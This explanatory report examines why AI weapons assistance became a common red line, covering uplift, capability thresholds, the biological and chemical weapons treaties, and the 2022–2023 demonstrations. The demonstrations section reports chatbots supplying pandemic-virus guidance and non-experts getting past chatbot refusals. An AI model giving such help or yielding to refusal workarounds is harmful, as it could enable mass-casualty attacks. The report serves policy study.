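# Why help with mass-casualty weapons became the most common trigger in AI red-line proposals

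## Red lines, weapons assistance and the explanations for its prominence

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what people may use it for, that its proponents want to hold under all circumstances. Scientists, companies, campaigners and governments have published many lists of red lines since 2023, and the lists differ considerably in length, purpose and legal weight. Most of them rule out AI systems helping anyone make biological or chemical weapons. The term "weapons assistance" covers help from an AI system in designing, making, acquiring or using weapons that can kill many people.

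Observers disagree about why weapons assistance is so common in red-line proposals. Their explanations range from the existence of treaties to the grants of a single foundation, and each implies something different about which lists would include it, where it would appear on them and when it would have been added.

### The terms

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a reason for writing lists of red lines at a talk in Hong Kong in January 2025. He said that a general-purpose system can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to write down what safety means, but people can write down some things they definitely do not want (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*).

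The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025 for an international agreement, divides red lines into limits on uses and limits on behaviours. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), an article by Russell and eight others, gives an example of each. The European Union's restrictions on AI-based video surveillance limit a use, because they bind the people who run the cameras. A rule that an AI agent must never spy through a webcam limits a behaviour, because it binds the system even when a user's request is legitimate. Both the campaign and the article class weapons assistance as a behaviour, but it fits that category awkwardly because the harm needs a person who wants a weapon. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) adds capabilities as a third category, so a red line can also concern what a system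 is able to do, whether or not anyone has asked it to.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, a standing category in defence and security policy. Examples are, respectively, a nerve agent, a cultured pathogen, a device that scatters radioactive material and an atomic bomb. Some authors add explosives and write CBRNE. The label is often broader than the work it describes. OpenAI's framework covers only the biological and chemical parts. Anthropic's threshold covers all four, but the company has said that it concentrates on the biological risks with the largest consequences.

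Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. Suppose that forty people without laboratory training attempt a harmless task that resembles one step of weapons production. Twenty have textbooks and a search engine, and two of them succeed. The other twenty also have an AI model, and seven succeed. The uplift is 25 percentage points. If seven had succeeded in both groups, the uplift would be zero, however much chemistry information the model could provide. The choice of baseline matters because the same model can show large uplift on one baseline and little on another. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals as examples of baseline sources. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, while an early Anthropic policy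 compared the company's models with the search engines and textbooks of the day.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator must act. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one such threshold at the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree, or a similar background, obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares that policy with those of eleven other developers.

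A trigger is the finding or event that, under a rule or proposal, sets off a required response. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls triggers tripwires and builds them into "if-then commitments". In his example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it, delaying release or further development only if necessary. Triggers can also concern things other than weapons. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment from 2020 under which developers would pause if a model showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. A red line without a trigger does not specify what anyone must do once a system crosses it.

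### Four senses of "most common"

An item can count as the most common because it appears on more lists than any other, because authors put it first, because legislators write it into binding law, or because in practice it is what stops a training run or a release. People who call weapons assistance the standard red line seldom specify which of these they mean. The five documents below are invented.

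| Invented document | Items, in order | Binding law? | Halts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' statement | Self-replication; weapons assistance; deception | No | None |
| Company policy A | Cyberattack; weapons assistance | No | One, over cyberattack |
| Company policy B | Loss of control; weapons assistance | No | None |
| Draft treaty | Self-replication; weapons assistance; cyberattack | No | None |
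| National statute | Social scoring; covert impersonation of humans | Yes | None |

Weapons assistance appears in four of the five documents in the table, twice as many as the next most common triggers. But it comes first in none of them, the only statute omits it, and the only halt had another cause.

The senses also diverge in real documents. Position is probably the weakest measure, since authors do not always rank what they list. For example, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which a group of Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing, lists weapons third of five but describes its list as non-exhaustive and gives no order of importance.

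In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. An item that most lists frame as a behaviour or capability of the system is therefore at a disadvantage in legislation, even if it is popular elsewhere. The sample excludes the United States and China, where developers build most of the strongest models.

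*Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 forum post, argues that developers and commentators respond to each new capability by disputing definitions after release, and that no clean public measurement shows when models began to give novices real uplift. If nobody can observe when a trigger has been met, it will rarely cause a halt, however many documents include it.

### Four explanations and what they predict

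One explanation is treaty precedent. The biological and chemical weapons conventions already forbid what the AI system would be helping with, so anyone drafting a red line can use an existing prohibition instead of arguing for a new one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, traces the idea of an AI red line partly to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage. If this explanation is right, harms without a treaty, such as large-scale manipulation and self-copying software, should reach the lists later, in vaguer language, and find fewer governments willing to sign. Taken strictly, the explanation also predicts that help with landmines should appear, because they do have a treaty. If the lists leave landmines out, a treaty is not enough to get a harm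 listed, and some other factor must also affect which harms are chosen.

Legibility is how readily officials of different parties or countries recognise a risk as theirs to deal with. A defence ministry has staff who work on pathogens and nerve agents, and they can understand why a terrorist should not get expert advice on either without a theory of machine intelligence. The *Global Call* makes a related argument for red lines in general, describing them as the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree. If legibility explains the prominence of weapons assistance, the item should survive a change of government and appear on both American and Chinese lists.

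"Survive" can be measured in different ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that staffing cuts early in the second Trump administration depleted the White House's expertise on biological attacks, and that by August 2026 the White House was working to strengthen its safeguards. A test based only on policy documents could find continuity throughout a period in which a staff count would show a break and a recovery. The legibility explanation is about whether officials recognise a risk, so the wording of documents is the fairer test of it, although a risk that officials recognise but do not staff is legible only in a weak sense.

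If scale of harm explains the pattern, rank should follow expected deaths (the probability of an event multiplied by its death toll). Nuclear weapons and loss of control (an AI system acting outside human oversight in a way people cannot readily stop) should then rank at least as high as biological weapons. Chemical weapons should rank well below, because their plausible toll is lower than a pandemic's. A defender of the explanation can reply that only the deaths AI assistance would add are relevant. An atomic bomb needs fissile material that no chatbot can supply, whereas Karnofsky thinks it plausible that someone with the right expertise could make some chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget and without especially hard-to-obtain materials. That reply may explain why nuclear weapons rank low, but it doesn't explain the rank of loss of control, where AI would be the entire cause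 of the deaths.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, with each expert able to see the others' reasoning and revise. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The five most severe risks included weapons and cyberattacks (treated as one risk), power centralization, and false information. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers and states to race, had the same mean severity as dangerous AI capabilities, 3.49 out of 5, and the experts gave them a 16.6 and a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe, respectively. If the scale of harm alone determined red lines, all of these risks would be standard ones. These ratings are only a rough guide, however, because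 they combine deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions in one measure. They also give no separate figure for biological weapons, and according to the study's notes, an AI system helping to synthesise a bioweapon could belong under either weapons or dangerous capabilities.

The remaining explanation is psychological, that people worry about what they can picture. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies CBRN risk as intentional, linear and first-order, with a direct pathway from the misuse of a capable model to the harm. A malicious person asks a model for help, the model provides it, and an attack follows. Loss of control has no human villain, and its steps are harder to describe. If risks make the red-line lists because they are easy to imagine, attention to them should jump after vivid demonstrations and come before measured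 evidence of danger.

Some of the literature fits that order of events. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies, found them nascent and often speculative or limited in method, and judged that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. By then weapons assistance had been on company and scientific lists for months. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that biological attacks have been extremely rare in history and warns against hype. Neither observation is strong evidence alone. Attacks would be rare if few people had the expertise, and the worry is that AI would supply it. A prudent planner would also act before the evidence is in. Karnofsky openly defends doing so because developers will not wait for thorough cost-benefit analysis before they build larger systems. Vividness and prudence could be distinguished by looking at harms that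 are just as poorly measured but harder to picture, which should appear on the lists equally early if prudence is the explanation and be missing if vividness is.

### Three rival explanations

Weapons assistance may be easier to define and test than the alternatives. Karnofsky requires that a tripwire's description guide the design of an evaluation, and he sketches one for weapons assistance. Amateurs would attempt a laboratory task as hard as part of real weapons production, but with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people. Evaluators would then compare those who had the model with those who did not. His tripwire for persuasion is also testable, by the cost of each vote changed, but he has much more trouble estimating the damage. If this rival explanation is right, the items with the sharpest tests will be the most common, and the wording of thresholds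 will converge as testing improves.

Authors sympathetic to red lines doubt that weapons assistance is easy to define. The World Economic Forum article says a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross and universal, but that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define clearly because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that "meaningful uplift" lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Although the prohibition is easy to state and the experiment is easy to describe, it remains unclear how much help is too much.

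A more cynical explanation is that developers give up almost no revenue by forbidding help with mass-casualty weapons, because hardly any paying customers want it. This would lead us to expect public warnings like the open letter that the heads of five AI developers and laboratories signed in June 2026, which warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It would also lead us to expect rarer or weaker limits on profitable uses. Khlaaf (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argues along these lines that a focus on hypothetical CBRN weapons has crowded out discussion of how militaries already use commercial models for surveillance and target selection.

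Preventing weapons assistance is harder than forbidding it, though. Karnofsky includes the item partly because the safeguards are difficult. A model has to refuse reliably under deliberate pressure, and its developer has to protect the trained model from theft. Companies also sometimes keep limits that could lose them money. The *Global Call* cites Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. TIME suggests that companies' promises on weapons come from both genuine concern and fear of legal liability, and a company that fears liability sees the risk as potentially expensive.

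The last rival explanation is that a small network of funders and experts put weapons assistance on the agenda. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) cited two grants to the think tank RAND that year, $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. If this explanation is right, weapons assistance should appear first where the network had staff, early documents should rely on the same few studies, and authors with no tie to the funder, especially in China, should give it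 less room. The Chinese case is the one that distinguishes this explanation from legibility, since both predict early prominence in Washington.

*Propaganda or Science*, a forum post on the papers that policy writers cited for the danger of openly released models, makes the strongest version of the accusation. It says that almost all the bad papers it examined had Open Philanthropy funding, and it accuses the foundation of paying for research that always reaches the same result. Smith replied that the foundation had also funded work arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk, and that the post had not cited it. This reply seriously weakens the claim that the foundation paid for a conclusion. It does not rule out the narrower claim that policy writers drew on the alarming half of a literature with one main funder, which can be tested by checking what the policy papers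 cite.

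## The biological and chemical weapons conventions as a legal basis

Funders may have drawn attention to weapons assistance, but a prohibition on it already existed. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has barred states from helping one another acquire biological weapons since 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has barred them from helping anyone acquire chemical weapons since 1997, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw both kinds of weapon for private persons. All three texts predate modern AI, so the treaty-precedent explanation depends on how well their wording applies to a company that releases a model and a stranger who misuses it.

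| Text | Dates | States under it | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Opened 10 April 1972, in force 26 March 1975 | 189 | No inspectorate |
| CWC | Opened 13 January 1993, in force 29 April 1997 | 193 | Inspectors based in The Hague |
| Resolution 1540 | Adopted 28 April 2004 | Every UN member | A Security Council committee, from national reports |

The BWC figure comes from *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which also lists four states that have signed but not ratified. The CWC figure is from November 2026 and appears in TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The United States, Russia and China belong to both conventions. Egypt and Israel belong to neither, but the resolution binds them as UN members.

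### The operative articles

Article I of the BWC bars parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them.

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bars parties from transferring the forbidden items to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance is narrower. A party may not assist, encourage or induce "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire the items, a phrase that leaves out individuals. (UNODA's summary uses "anyone" here, which is broader than the article.) Later review conferences, which the parties hold about every five years, declared that Article III covers recipients below the level of the state. That covers the transfer of a pathogen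 to such recipients, but it less clearly covers advice.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention concerns private conduct. Each party must take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A state that passes a criminal law but never enforces it has prohibited these activities without preventing them. However, Article IV does not mention assistance.

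The CWC closes most of these gaps. Under Article I(1)(d), a party may never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, with criminal penalties. Since assistance is one of the forbidden acts, states must outlaw private assistance too. A party must also apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad, although this duty covers individuals but not companies. *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, from India's National Authority CWC, reproduces a schedule that complies very literally, by giving Article I legal force in India word for word.

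Resolution 1540 binds all UN members, including those that have not joined the conventions, because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council acted less than three months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution targets non-state actors, meaning persons or groups not acting for a government. Paragraph 1 forbids states to give them any form of support in seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws against private weapons work, including attempts, financing and assistance. Paragraph 3 requires controls on "related materials", which a footnote defines as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for such weapons and are already covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or listed on a national control list.

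### The general-purpose criterion

Both conventions define their weapons mainly by purpose, an approach lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Under Article II of the CWC, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. Likewise, a laboratory that tests vaccines can justify a small anthrax culture but would struggle to justify a tonne of it.

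The criterion lets the conventions cover unforeseen inventions, and the BWC's review conferences have repeatedly affirmed that Article I applies to new science. If a model designed a toxin that no organism has ever produced, a state that made the toxin for hostile use would breach Article I as it is already written.

The CWC also has schedules, which are lists of named chemicals that states must declare and inspectors check. A chemical that isn't on these lists can still be a chemical weapon. This matters for AI because, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the CWC, thousands of possible relatives of known nerve agents and other warfare chemicals may be just as lethal yet fall outside current controls. An AI model that found one would provide a way around routine inspection, but a state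 that made the chemical as a weapon would still break the convention.

### What the texts give an AI red line

Governments already agree that these weapons are wrong. Daniel Feakes, then head of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, told UN News in *Terrorists potentially target millions in makeshift biological weapons ‘laboratories’, UN forum hears* (2018) that no state says it needs biological weapons. Governments do accuse one another of violations, but they rely on the shared rule when they do. In November 2026, the United Kingdom accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called this a violation of Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Nobody could make an equivalent accusation about self-copying software, because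 no treaty article prohibits it.

The phrase "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" also needs only a new subject to become a rule for AI systems or their developers. The Beijing scientists' statement refers to both conventions, and the ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 cited them along with Resolution 1540.

The treaties' wording alone can't explain why the item is so popular. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines forbids assistance in the same words as the CWC, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. If treaty precedent matters, it is probably precedent that the rival powers share, which makes this explanation similar to the one based on legibility.

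The two conventions also cover only part of the category CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). No disarmament treaty bans radiological weapons as a class, and Resolution 1540 names only nuclear, chemical and biological ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, so it does not ban nuclear weapons for everyone. A list that rules out help with all four kinds of weapon must have taken at least part of its scope from a source other than these treaties.

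The conventions are perhaps most useful because they already require governments to have criminal laws against weapons work by private persons. Scientists and campaigners who publish red lines can't legislate, and companies can rewrite their own policies. A legislature that extended those criminal laws to AI developers would be carrying out an existing obligation, which is politically easier than creating a new one.

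### What the texts lack

None of the three texts contains a capability threshold or gives a regulator a number or test to apply. Negotiators had no reason to specify how much knowledge a machine may have.

The conventions also have no rule on a model that could help someone make a weapon but has not done so. The BWC does apply before any harm occurs, since a stock of anthrax without peaceful justification violates it even if the anthrax is never used. But a general-purpose model contains no agent, and its developer can point to millions of peaceful uses. The general-purpose criterion, which makes the conventions adaptable to new weapons, therefore favours the developer in this case.

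The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no verification system. Fluegel (2025) describes it as essentially a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings" in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the United States refused to support it in 2001. Some specialists now think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment can make a therapy or a weapon and an observer cannot immediately tell which. UN News contrasted the BWC's handful of administrators with the roughly 500 staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A party that suspects a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate. Russia made the first such request in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted it down.

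Unlike the biological convention, the chemical convention has inspectors, and OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes their regular visits to military and industrial facilities. They examine chemicals and plants but have no mandate to examine AI models. Inspections could therefore help detect a chemical weapon but not a dangerous model, which limits the chemical convention's advantage over the biological one as a basis for an AI red line.

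### A company in state A and a user in state B

Suppose a company in state A releases a chat model to the public. A user in state B, acting alone, asks the model for help with a weapon, and it provides some. Both states have joined both conventions. The company does not know that the user exists.

Only states can break the BWC, so neither the user nor the company has broken it. State A would breach Article III only if the company's conduct counted as the state's. Under the general law of state responsibility, the company would have to exercise governmental authority or act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and an ordinary commercial release involves none of these. Even if the conduct did count as the state's, the ban on transfers covers agents, weapons and equipment, to which a page of advice bears little resemblance, and the ban on assistance does not mention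 individuals.

State B is more exposed to a claim of breach. If it has no law against private biological weapons work, it was already in breach of Article IV before the user made the request. If it has such a law and enforces it with reasonable care, a single undetected offender probably does not put it in breach, because lawyers usually read a duty to prevent something as a duty to make a diligent effort to prevent it.

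State A has more obligations if the weapon is chemical. Article VII of the CWC requires it to outlaw assistance by companies on its territory to anyone, anywhere. A is in breach if it has no such law. If it has one, its courts must decide whether the company "assisted" the user. The CWC does not define "assist" or specify what the helper must know or intend. The nearest general rule, which covers states that aid other states, requires knowledge of the circumstances of the wrongful act. National criminal laws commonly require an accomplice to know about the crime or to intend it, and the company is innocent under both this standard and the rule for states.

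Resolution 1540 would apply even if A and B had joined neither convention. The user has committed an offence if B has the law that paragraph 2 requires, and an attempt is enough. Under A's law, the company's liability as a helper again depends on what it knew. The result could differ under paragraph 3 if A had put models with a certain level of biological ability on its export control list. The company would then have needed a licence to release one abroad, and releasing it without one could be an offence whatever the company knew about its users. However, no multilateral text requires A to list models, so a state that wants such a rule has to set the threshold itself.

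The outcome depends on what the company knew. If its monitoring staff had read the user's messages, understood the plan and let the conversation continue, the company knew of a particular crime, and any further help looks like assistance. If the weapon is chemical, A's duty to outlaw that help comes from the CWC. If it is biological, the clearest source of the duty is Resolution 1540, because Article IV of the BWC omits assistance. If an automated filter had flagged the messages but no employee had read them, the outcome would depend on A's rules on corporate knowledge.

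The company might instead know nothing about the user or any crime, but know from its own tests before release that the model gives novices substantial help with weapons. A national court might call the release reckless or negligent, but none of the three texts clearly requires a state to punish such recklessness. Yet developers write capability thresholds for this situation, and it is the one that an AI red line most needs to cover.

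### AI at The Hague

The OPCW's scientific advisers began following AI before chatbots were a public concern. They discussed its applications at a workshop in Brazil in 2017, and their 2018 report to the CWC's review conference included a section on big data, informatics and AI. These dates are some evidence against the idea that a single network of funders put the subject on the agenda. But the advisers were following chemistry software generally and proposed no limits on what a model may do, so their early interest shows only that the treaty body could take up AI as part of its ordinary work.

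In 2025 a temporary group of fifteen members from fourteen states studied AI for the OPCW. The European Union and the United States helped pay for its activities, and China hosted its second meeting, in Shanghai. This is direct but modest evidence for the legibility explanation, because American and Chinese officials could support work on AI and chemical weapons through a body their countries already belonged to.

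The group's report, OPCW's publication of March 2026, stops short of adopting a list of AI misuse risks. It recommends that the organisation develop a list of indicators by which national authorities could recognise misuse, perhaps through workshops with their experts, and offers four candidates:

- someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals, or new relatives of them, without a legitimate context;
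- someone sends unusual patterns of queries to a platform that plans chemical synthesis;
- someone uses an anonymised connection for sensitive queries;
- someone rapidly prototypes novel precursors or intermediates.

All four describe a user's conduct rather than a model's capabilities. The first is close to the general-purpose criterion, restated as a warning sign. The proposal is wider than the convention in one respect, because the group counts mistakes and ignorance as misuse. Under the convention, a chemist who makes a toxic compound by accident has no prohibited purpose.

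The report comes closer to a capability rule when it discusses companies that sell synthesis software. Possible measures include identity checks, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and "red-flag" evaluations, which are tests before deployment for abilities with severe potential for misuse. But under the formal recommendation, the OPCW's secretariat would only keep a list of vendors, make them aware of the risks and promote active governance. Half of the sixteen recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations and train inspectors.

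The working group also found that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give incomplete information once customers can order experiments from remote automated laboratories. A user who never handles a precursor would leave fewer of the traces that authorities traditionally look for, which adds to the case for controls on the software.

### AI at the United Nations and in Geneva

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". According to Fluegel, this was a surprise after more than two decades of American reluctance, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel conceded that AI could not close the verification gap alone but urged other parties to use the political opening, for instance by asking for American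 AI tools to help poorer countries prepare their voluntary reports under the convention.

The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) is much more sceptical. The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no fact sheet or briefing paper followed. When the parties met in Geneva that December, the United States submitted no working paper on the idea. It held a lunchtime event on 15 December at which Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, listed ways AI might help, including flagging problematic research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He first mentioned verification in his final paragraph and did not connect it with AI. On the same day, Russia's objection kept the annual meeting of parties from adopting an agenda. Given how little the United States did to develop the proposal, The Trench's scepticism seems the better reading of the proposal itself, though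 Fluegel may still be right about the change in American rhetoric.

The proposal is weak evidence that Washington accepted a red line against AI help with weapons. The plan would have used AI to check on states and placed no limit on any AI system. Trump described the danger as risky research on pathogens, which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic. His speech does suggest that his administration recognized the danger of biological weapons, though it was otherwise suspicious of multilateral bodies.

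A working group dating from the 2022 review conference had not finished its report on strengthening the BWC, and scheduled three more week-long sessions in Geneva for 2026. Its draft suggested a further group to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by pointing to recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature (CBW Events, 2026). Delegates were working from the draft's second revision that Tuesday, and officials had circulated a seventh by 27 August (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). One session remained before the December 2026 deadline (CBW Events, *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

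By the autumn, AI had become a routine item in discussions of both treaties. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, called for measures that cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel. That November, Britain told the CWC conference that AI was one of several pressures on the norm against chemical weapons, but called Russia the gravest threat.

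### Whether the conventions are sufficient

One argument for relying on the conventions is that their general-purpose criterion already covers any biological or chemical weapon that AI might help to create, and the CWC and Resolution 1540 already require states to outlaw deliberate private help. On this view, a new AI treaty would duplicate existing law and divert effort from enforcing it. States could instead amend their criminal codes and export control lists without waiting for one another. A new agreement also looks unlikely. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on the use of AI to create biological weapons "disconnected from reality". If he is right, the existing texts may be the only ones available, though they may still be inadequate.

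The conventions regulate purposes, but an AI red line arguably has to regulate capabilities. A developer with no hostile purpose can release a model that later helps thousands of strangers, including a few who intend harm. By the time a prosecutor can prove anyone's purpose, the model may be on computers around the world, and nobody can recall it.

This objection seems correct about the model in state A that had failed its safety tests, but it overstates how far the treaties depend on purpose. The CWC's schedules list chemicals partly for how toxic they are or how easily they can be made into a weapon. Factories that make certain scheduled chemicals must declare them and admit inspectors even when their business is innocent. Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 likewise concerns technology that someone could use for a weapon. Arms control therefore already supervises dangerous but lawful things,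 and a rule that developers must declare and test models above some level of ability would be similar, although there is no agreement on which models to list.

Experience suggests such agreement comes slowly. The parties to the CWC first added chemicals to the schedules in 2019, the year after, according to Britain, Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in England. The BWC has no schedules to extend. Its next review conference, due by 2027, could declare that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include testing AI models before release, which would give national regulators a treaty basis without an amendment. But review conferences work by consensus, so a single government could block the declaration.

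## The 2022–2023 demonstrations of AI and weapons

Within about sixteen months, a few scientists and one chief executive made AI-assisted weapons a subject of White House briefings and a Senate hearing. They drew on an experiment at a drug company, a box of test tubes, a classroom exercise and an AI developer's largely unpublished study. No public account of any of the four describes a comparison between people who used an AI model and people who did not. The first such comparisons were published in January 2024.

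### A drug company, a box and a classroom

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, to talk about how someone could misuse its drug-discovery software. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try it. They normally used the software to find medicines and avoid toxic side effects, but this time they had it look for toxic molecules. It generated 40,000 of them in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the company's scoring predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

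The experiment showed that an ordinary commercial tool could produce designs for poisons quickly and cheaply, but not that any of the new designs would work. Urbina and Ekins did not make or test any of the molecules, and they stopped narrowing down the list because they wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. To use a predicted molecule as a weapon, someone would still have to make, store and deliver it. Because the software was not a chatbot and its users were professional chemists, the experiment had little bearing on what a novice could do.

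Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors described the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for drug discovery companies, and the team briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That April, von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022) dismissed the fear as an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. If he is right, identifying more poisons would add little to what a terrorist could do, but it would still matter to the inspectors at The Hague, whose routine checks cover only listed chemicals.

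In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, entered the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. He brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. This account comes from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), and the date comes from a later essay, *How to solve AI biosecurity*.

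Casagrande showed that a person could turn a chatbot's answers into physical objects. But he was an expert, who could presumably tell a good answer from a bad one, and he did not assemble the ingredients. The briefing also did not show how far he would have got with just a library and a search engine. Bloomberg Law's account appeared more than a year after the briefing, so in 2023 the box probably influenced only the officials who saw it and those they talked to.

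The classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became public in June 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described how three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses and gave general guidance on how to obtain them. They offered most of this freely, and the groups that met refusals usually got around them.

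None of the groups worked without chatbots, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, and they had already heard experts lecture on deliberate pandemics. Nobody attempted laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations and called the exercise qualitative rather than rigorous. They also conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably guide non-experts to a pandemic and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one.

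"Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?" concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". This forecast depends on the judgement that would-be attackers mainly lacked knowledge of a suitable virus. If they also lack laboratory skill, the forecast is much too strong, and an hour of using chatbots could not show whether they do.

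### Amodei's testimony to the Senate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether its models could supply knowledge that is not found on Google or in textbooks and normally requires specialised expertise. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he reported that models could fill in some of the harder steps toward a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from these results, he warned of a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

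Amodei gave senators almost no way to check either claim in his testimony. He described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings, which is a defensible way to handle dangerous information. But this left the public with only a developer's summary of its own study and a projection from it. He supported the projection by citing the general pace of AI progress, and published no measurements of models' biological abilities over time that would justify a date.

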